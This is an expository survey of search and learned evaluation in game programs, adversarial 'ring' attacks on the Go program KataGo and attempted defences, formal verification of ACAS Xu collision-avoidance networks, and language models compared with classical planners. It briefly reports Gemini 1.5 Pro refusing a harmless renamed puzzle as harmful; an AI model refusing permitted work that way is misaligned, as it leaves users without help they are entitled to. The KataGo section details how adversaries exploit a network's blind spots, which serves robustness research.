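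AlphaZero also differed in several ways from Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, when the two played a match. AlphaZero had a learned evaluation, a different kind of search, and different hardware, running on four of Google's AI chips while Stockfish used 64 processor threads. It examined almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish. The match shows that good judgement can make up for a large difference in speed, but it doesn't show whether AlphaZero's kind of search was necessary.

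Stockfish's own developers came closer to isolating the effect of the evaluation. In August 2020 they added a small neural network as an alternative to their hand-written evaluation and kept the alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network gained about 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games, and about 89 in another test with more processor threads and more time. Although only parts of the network need updating after a typical move, it slowed the program to about half its former speed, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The website Lichess measured a similar slowdown, from 4 million positions to 2.25 million in the same amount of time. The gain of about 90 points already includes the effect of this slowdown.

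Stockfish's developers have since removed its hand-written evaluation altogether, according to the release notes for version 16.1. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, at 3444. Alpha-beta search has therefore remained competitive, but with a trained network evaluating the positions at the bottom of its tree.

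In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. They trained one with 270 million weights to predict the chance of winning after each legal move. It plays the move with the highest prediction, which takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position. On Lichess, it reached grandmaster level in fast games against humans, but its rating against other programs was almost 600 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap, including differences between the two groups of players and occasional tactical mistakes that do more damage against programs.

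The same study provides the most direct measurement of what search adds, because it tested Leela and AlphaZero with and without it. In a tournament between programs, Leela was rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move and 2418 when it chose moves using only its network's value estimates. The corresponding ratings for AlphaZero were 2470 and 1992. With a lead of 440 to 480 points, the version with search would be expected to score more than 90% against the version without it.

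The transformer depended on search more than its description suggests. It learned from 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to compute. It also had trouble finishing winning games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The team therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all had predictions above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. A network without explicit search may also still look ahead internally, and researchers have found signs of this in a Leela network.

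Search has limits of its own, as a game between Leela and Stockfish illustrates. From a losing position, Leela set up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after examining 11 billion positions. The game ended in a draw, even though Stockfish's score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves.

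### Attacking KataGo

Stockfish lost half a point in the fortress game because of an evaluation error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary's network began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When searching ahead, the adversary used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could therefore run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman opponent, so they started with early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved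 on to later ones and gradually gave them more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was still behind under the scoring rules it was set to use. The researchers fixed this with an explicit rule that let KataGo pass only when its remaining moves could not affect the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

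They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and then surrounded and captured the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The researchers tested it against KataGo with different amounts of search:

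| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games, but they are still remarkable. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 simulations. It was not a good Go player in general and lost to human amateurs.

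One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a human professional almost unbeatable.

More search reduced the weakness without removing it, probably because the search relies on the network both to propose moves and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network treats the ring as safe in almost every position, averaging thousands of evaluations cannot remove the error, because they are all wrong in the same direction. The network is also unlikely to propose moves that would rescue the ring. The search detects the danger only when its simulations get close to the capture. This fits the games, where KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the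 end, often until one move before it lost the ring. An exhaustive search would avoid this problem but is infeasible, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. KataGo could soon beat the original adversary, and won all 50 games in one test. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

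In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two defences of their own.

Despite Wu's defence, a new ring attack won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. An unrelated attack on a network from December 2023 led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then could not recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves that the rule made illegal.

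The next defence was to train KataGo against the latest adversary, train an adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. The final network reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games against it when the network used 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended network, won 81% of its games when the network used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence therefore helped somewhat, especially when combined with search.

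Their other idea was that the type of network might cause the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 simulations, so convolution alone is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely candidate, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter such positions. They also cite work on a hybrid of the two architectures that resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

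The newest network in these tests is more than two years old, so the win rates may not apply to the KataGo of 2026. Defending against a known attack was easy in every case, so a network's success against old adversaries is little evidence that the weakness has been fixed. To show that it has, someone would have to train new adversaries against the current network and fail to find one that reliably wins.

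### Which parts people can check

Some of the safety claims for explicit methods hold completely for game programs. Anyone can read the condition for winning. AlphaZero cannot play an illegal move, because the program sets the probability of every such move to zero. The rule against early passing also worked, because programmers could state exactly when passing was safe.

The ring attack is harder to rule out in this way. Amateurs quickly learn to defend against it, so an engineer could perhaps write a separate program that recognises a ring in danger. But it would address only a weakness someone had already found, and would not have stopped KataGo from giving away the two stones.

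Checking that a move is good is also much harder than checking a plan in the blocks world. To prove that a move wins, a program has to find an answer to every possible reply. Search can sometimes do this, for example when it finds a forced checkmate and has covered every defence. Chess programs also use tables, computed exhaustively in advance, that give a perfect move in every position with up to six pieces, and in some with seven. In most other positions the score is an estimate, and a wrong score, such as the +7 in the fortress game, can look as certain as a correct one.

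An operator who printed KataGo's search tree during one of the lost games could have followed every line and confirmed that every move was legal. The tree would also have shown a winning chance of over 99%, but not why the network evaluated the ring as safe. Deep Blue's evaluation was easier to inspect because each feature stood for something a chess player could name, such as a rook on an open file. Even so, its designers found it difficult to set the relative values of 8,000 features, and Stockfish's developers later replaced a readable evaluation with a stronger but less readable one.

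Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They compared positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other, and found that a few groups of units in one layer reacted very differently to the two. Training against the attack changed the same units. This gave them an idea of where the network handles rings, but they left a fuller explanation to further research.

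## Aircraft collision avoidance: verifying a computed table and the neural network that compresses it

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by training other programs to beat it. This method can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none. For much smaller networks, a program can sometimes prove this. Researchers developed many of the techniques for doing so on ACAS X, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. Its designers first computed the advice from an explicit model and stored it in a table, and later trained neural networks to substitute for one version of the table.

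All large commercial aircraft have to carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a newer system, ACAS X, to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts. Its main version tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, tells the aircraft to turn left or right.

### Computing the table

The designers of ACAS X modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each step. The state includes the aircraft's speeds and relative position, and the actions are the pieces of advice the system can give. The model assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert.

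The blocks planner could return a fixed sequence of actions because it knew what each action would do. Nobody knows exactly how two pilots will fly, so ACAS X needs a policy, with advice for every state the aircraft might reach. Dynamic programming computes this policy by working backwards from the end of the encounter. The value V(s) of a state s is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards, and the program calculates it with the Bellman equation:

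V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 5. In one second, the two aircraft will be in either a comfortable state or a dangerous one. The program has already calculated an expected penalty of 2 for the comfortable state and 200 for the dangerous one, where the chance of collision is 2%. The probability of reaching the dangerous state is 10% without an alert and 1% if the system tells the pilot to climb.

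- No alert: 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8
- Climb: 5 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200 = 8.98

The value of the current state is therefore 8.98, and the best advice is to climb. If the aircraft were further apart and the probability of the dangerous state without an alert were only 2%, staying silent would be the better choice, with a penalty of 5.96.

The program stores the scores and moves on to earlier states, whose values depend on the ones it has just calculated. In flight, the system looks up the current situation, interpolates between nearby entries, and gives the advice with the lowest score. (The full model also allows for sensors that do not measure the state exactly.)

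Anyone can read the penalties and see what the designers wanted, but the table is optimal only on average, and only if the probabilities are right. It may accept a small risk of collision to avoid a large number of alerts. It is also too big to check by reading. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the core table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases.

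### Proving which advice is safe

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by ignoring how the table had been computed. They used the geometry of an encounter to work out when each piece of advice is safe, and wrote the result as a formula describing a "safe region" for the advice.

They surrounded each aircraft with an imaginary zone shaped like a hockey puck, which the other aircraft must not enter. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains that they also reduced the encounter to two dimensions, height and horizontal distance.

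Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching each other at a combined 800 feet per second. They must not come within 500 feet horizontally while they are less than 100 feet apart vertically. The system tells one of them to climb at 25 feet per second. That aircraft needs four seconds to gain 100 feet, and in that time the two get 3,200 feet closer. The advice is safe if they are at least 3,700 feet apart when the climb begins. The real formulas also cover other altitudes and speeds, and allow for the time an aircraft takes to reach its new climb rate.

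According to *Active Corners*, the proof took hundreds of hours of human work. The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) states the theorem as a conditional. If the first piece of advice is safe when the encounter begins, and the system only switches to advice that is safe at the moment of the switch, then the aircraft will not collide, however many times the advice changes. The proof relies on assumptions, such as how quickly pilots react. The 2021 work on ACAS X extended the approach to an intruder whose pilot makes independent decisions.

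A program can compare the table with the theorem by looking up the table's advice for a situation and testing whether the situation lies in the safe region for that advice. Jeannin and colleagues examined the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. A conflict does not always mean the table is at fault. If the aircraft in the example were only 2,000 feet apart, neither climbing nor descending at 25 feet per second would be enough, but the table would still have to recommend something. Engineers therefore have to examine the conflicts and decide which ones could have been avoided with better advice.

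The formulas contain symbols where the table has fixed numbers. When the FAA changes the table, researchers can reuse the formulas without repeating the proof, which is the laborious part of the work.

### Replacing the ACAS Xu table with networks

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that this was too much for an aircraft's certified onboard computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 neural networks that could replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which can take nine values.

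Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns scores for a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. As with the table, the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

The networks save memory but are harder to check. A table has a finite number of entries, with simple interpolation between them, whereas a network's scores between two tested inputs are much harder to predict. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

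### Bounds and case-splitting

A verifier for neural networks checks whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values for each unit, one layer at a time. A unit in the ACAS Xu networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

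Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The first unit's value lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be anything from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2, so they don't prove the property. But y can never be 2, because x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0 in the second. The method allows this because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x. In a network with several layers, each layer can add to this error, until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

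Case-splitting gets rid of the error. The first unit always equals x + 1, because x + 1 is never negative. The second unit can behave in two ways:

- If x is at most 0, the second unit is 0. Then y = x + 1, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 0, the second unit is x. Then y = x + 1 − x = 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every input. Even after the split, the separate ranges in the second case allow y to reach 2, so the verifier must also account for x cancelling out. It can do this with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, because the network is linear within each case.

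Verifying an ACAS Xu network is difficult because each of its 300 ReLU units can be in one of two cases, so a proof could require checking up to 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Their algorithm, Reluplex, tries to avoid splitting units into separate cases. While it looks for an input that violates the property, it lets a unit's value temporarily differ from the ReLU function's output, then corrects it. It splits a unit only after correcting it repeatedly. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit, and after it had split about 10% of the units, the ranges often determined which case applied to all the others.

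General-purpose solvers performed poorly on these networks. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple problems to four SMT solvers and a commercial optimisation program, with a limit of four hours per problem. The optimisation program solved three, two of the SMT solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

### What Reluplex proved

They then tested ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks ought to have. These six show the range of results:

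| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | never "clear of conflict" | holds for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | holds for 1 network, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
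| Intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right turn | holds for the network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | never a strong turn | no answer | ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | fails for the network tested | 11 hours |

For the last property, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

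The developers treated the 35 failures differently. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away, and the developers decided this was acceptable. A verifier can show that a network violates a property, but people have to judge whether the network or the property is wrong. The developers' judgement would have been more convincing if they had made it before seeing the result.

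Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been much slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee the proofs were sound.

### From the network to the flight path

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. The networks give new advice every second, and whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole series and on how the aircraft move in response. If an intruder is directly ahead, a network may correctly advise a turn, but the turn may come too late, or later advice may reverse it. To rule this out, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. Those regions were for climbing and descending, however, so ACAS Xu would need new ones.

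Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the complete loop of networks and aircraft. They made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each instruction immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Only a finite number of inputs is then possible.
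2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Run the networks on those rounded states, and keep the ones where the advice leads to the collision.
4. Repeat this until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

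If every path runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. If a path reaches the starting distance, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Bak and Tran began with about 1.27 million sets and found collisions within a minute. They replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different as network inputs, and Bak and Tran think the jump was probably the cause.

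Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounding was safe. They found a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks even at the higher speeds, but engineers could make it apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the networks behave like a large lookup table again.

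The study also shows how much simulation can miss. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same favourable assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision. In 150 million simulations with a changing altitude difference, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

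These were early prototype networks, so the collisions are not evidence about the systems that aircraft carry today. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, and the table might have led to some of the same collisions, particularly where the intruder was already too close when the system became active.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). ACAS Xu is still one of the tests, but it has become easy. Three of the 2026 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples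 to the other 47. The solved problems include all five on which Reluplex ran out of time.

The best tools now run on graphics processors and replace simple ranges with linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the input. In the two-unit example, ReLU(x) is never less than x, so y is at most x + 1 − x = 1, which proves the property without any splitting. The tools split units into cases only where these bounds are too loose.

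An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. The 2026 competition also included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, where the task was to prove that slightly changing the pixels would not change the classification. The best tool settled 80% of these 200 problems, but its developers had proposed this test and had left out the problems that a simpler method could already solve. The largest network had 138 million weights, but some of its 18 problems involved changing only one pixel. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The best tools solved 95% of the problems in a set that included image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights, partly because these networks have only five inputs.

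Verifiers can have errors too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main part of the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and an unfinished prototype had 955. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to supply a proof, so that a separate checker can confirm the tool's result.

Language models are far larger than the networks verified in these tests. Most are transformers, and the competition's transformers, which classify images, have at most 76,000 weights and three layers. A language model with 100 billion weights is more than a million times as large. One of the competition's tests uses sentences, such as different ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only a classifier with about 4,000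 weights that takes 30 of these numbers as input. A proof covers a box around the numbers for some known rephrasings, and a new rephrasing may fall outside it. Duong, Le and Nguyen have begun work on methods for larger models in a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*.

Faster tools would not solve the whole problem, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only observe a model's answers may have to try every sequence. To avoid this, the verifier needs inputs with a structure it can use, such as the continuous ranges of distance and speed in ACAS Xu.

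It is also unclear what the verifier should prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if we could define correct behaviour precisely, we would probably not need a neural network. ACAS Xu is an exception because its developers already had a table and needed the networks only to save memory. A collision can also be defined simply, as a distance in feet, but nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful or misleading answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends verifying the smaller, well-defined parts of a system that contains a large model, and enforcing safety rules while the system runs.

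## Language models against classical planners

A program can check a language model's plan by replaying it, as it would any other plan, even though verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. Planning is therefore a useful test of whether these models can reason correctly over many steps. Between 2022 and 2026, they went from failing almost completely to roughly matching the best planners.

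### Stacking blocks under scrambled names

*PlanBench* (2022) describes the best-known early test, built by a group at Arizona State University. Its most used part has 600 blocks-world problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that the best ordinary language model as of September 2024 solved 62.6% of these problems. GPT-4 solved about 35%.

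The group also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", holding it becomes "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" it. Renaming makes no difference to a planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. But no ordinary language model solved even 5% of the renamed problems, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the request as harmful. When the researchers added a dictionary that translated every term back into the original, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. They concluded that the models were mostly retrieving similar material from their training data instead of working out the consequences of each action.

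OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and each needing at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%.

o1-preview also often failed to identify impossible tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition to each, and the model correctly labelled 27 of them unsolvable. In 54 cases it produced a full plan anyway. Its explanation for one wrong answer was that a block counted as "on" another because it was somewhere above it.

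Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved all 600 problems under every set of names, taking about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer. o1-preview took between 40 and 111 seconds on average and cost $42 per 100 problems.

### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's problems are tiny by the standards of planning research. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and later revised the paper to include a model from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the solutions. The largest blocks-world tasks have 477 blocks, and some plans need over 1,000 steps.

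Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The three planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. A program called VAL checked the models' plans by replaying them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding good plans, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204. Corrêa and Seipp had helped develop Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

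The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
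| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same short pattern of actions many times. Once a model has found the pattern, it needs little search. Gemini's written reasoning shows a similar approach in Blocksworld, where it often put every block on the table and then built the towers. Planners did best in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Choosing the best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, so the result does not show that language models have overtaken planners in general.

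Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, but GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1, which had solved 20 tasks with ordinary names, solved none.

Replacing names with random ones does not fully rule out the possibility that Gemini relied on memory. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on solutions to similar problems in its training data. It never identified the other four domains. With scrambled names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, whereas the drop should have been much larger in the four unidentified domains if recognition explained its success. The written reasoning does not settle what happens inside the network, which researchers have studied more directly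 in small networks trained to play Sokoban.

Some of the plans were very long. GPT-5 produced a correct lift plan with 1,729 steps, whereas GPT-3.5 had not solved a single task.

The comparison counts solved tasks but not the computing resources used to solve them. The planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Corrêa and colleagues say the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners.

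Other results from 2026 are less consistent. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct planning in three domains. GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 6.2% to 64.2%, and Claude 4.6's from 56.1% to 97.9%. GPT-5.2's lowest score is surprising given how well GPT-5 did on harder tasks, and may reflect differences in prompts or settings. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the predicates of small blocks-world problems in stages. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. Changing names can therefore still impair planning, although the effect varies greatly between models.

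### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, researchers at Apple published a more pessimistic study, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and block-stacking, and gradually increased the size of the puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

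Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and this objection invalidates part of the results. They also objected that full solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' output limits. A puzzle with 15 discs, for example, takes 32,767 moves. This objection is weaker for a puzzle with 10 discs, which takes only 1,023 moves.

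GPT-5's lift plan is longer than that, so the Apple results do not establish a permanent limit on how long a correct plan can be. However, the lift problem is more forgiving, because passengers can travel in almost any order. In the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move can make the rest of a memorised solution illegal.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a robotics study from Tufts University vindicates the Apple paper. In the study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs.

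The team compared π0 with a hybrid system. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chose the moves, an object detector located the blocks, and small trained networks moved the arm. The hybrid learned its action model from 50 demonstrations of stacking, with human labels for the main states, and its training included no complete games. The team fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. They also trained a version of π0 that received each step of a correct plan as an instruction.

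| System | Single move | Three blocks | Four blocks | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% | 78% | 0.85 MJ |
| π0 | 87% | 34% | 0% | 68.5 MJ |
| π0 with correct plans | 59.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.9 MJ |

Most of the gap between π0 and the hybrid in the three-block game probably comes from how reliably the arm moves, rather than from symbolic planning. The game takes seven moves. If each of π0's moves succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, it should complete 0.87⁷, or about 38%, of games, which is close to its actual 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. The version of π0 with correct plans did worst of all, so π0 cannot have failed for lack of a plan. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to errors in carrying out movements.

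Both versions of π0 failed to generalise to the four-block game. They tended to begin as if there were three blocks, even when instructed otherwise. The hybrid's planner only needed to solve a new problem with the same action model.

The team also tested language models that accept images, using them as planners for the same game. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans, but GPT-5, given pictures of the start and the goal, produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 tests. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that neural networks cannot plan. Its evidence for the hybrid's efficiency is stronger, since training took 34 minutes instead of more than a day and a half. But the team tested only one vision-language-action model, on one highly structured game, in simulation.

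*SkipVLA* (2026) tested a different hybrid on a real robot, using classical planning to skip some of the network's steps. In successful trials of three pick-and-place tasks, this reduced the onboard computer's average energy use by 52.4% with one network and 29.1% with another.

### Three ways to combine them

In LLM-Modulo, an approach proposed by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model proposes a plan and a checker accepts or rejects it. Suppose the task is the earlier one with C on A, where the goal is A on B and B on C. The exchange might go as follows:

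1. The model proposes stack(A, B), then stack(B, C). The checker rejects the first action because clear(A) is false.
2. The model adds unstack(C, A) at the beginning. The checker now accepts the first two actions but rejects stack(B, C), because A is on B.
3. The model swaps the last two actions, and the checker accepts the plan.

The combined system is sound because it returns only plans that have passed the check, but it is incomplete because the model may never propose a correct plan. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach solved 82% of a subset of PlanBench's blocks-world problems and 70% of problems in a logistics domain.

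A language model can write the action model and leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. This addresses the old difficulty that an engineer has to describe every action by hand. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) gave a vision-language model one demonstration of a robot task, a plain-language description of the task, and a list of action names. The model wrote the PDDL files and corrected them using feedback from attempts to carry out the plan. On household and engine-maintenance tasks, the system succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a vision-language model planned directly. The planner's guarantees apply to a description that a neural network wrote, so an error in that description can affect every plan.

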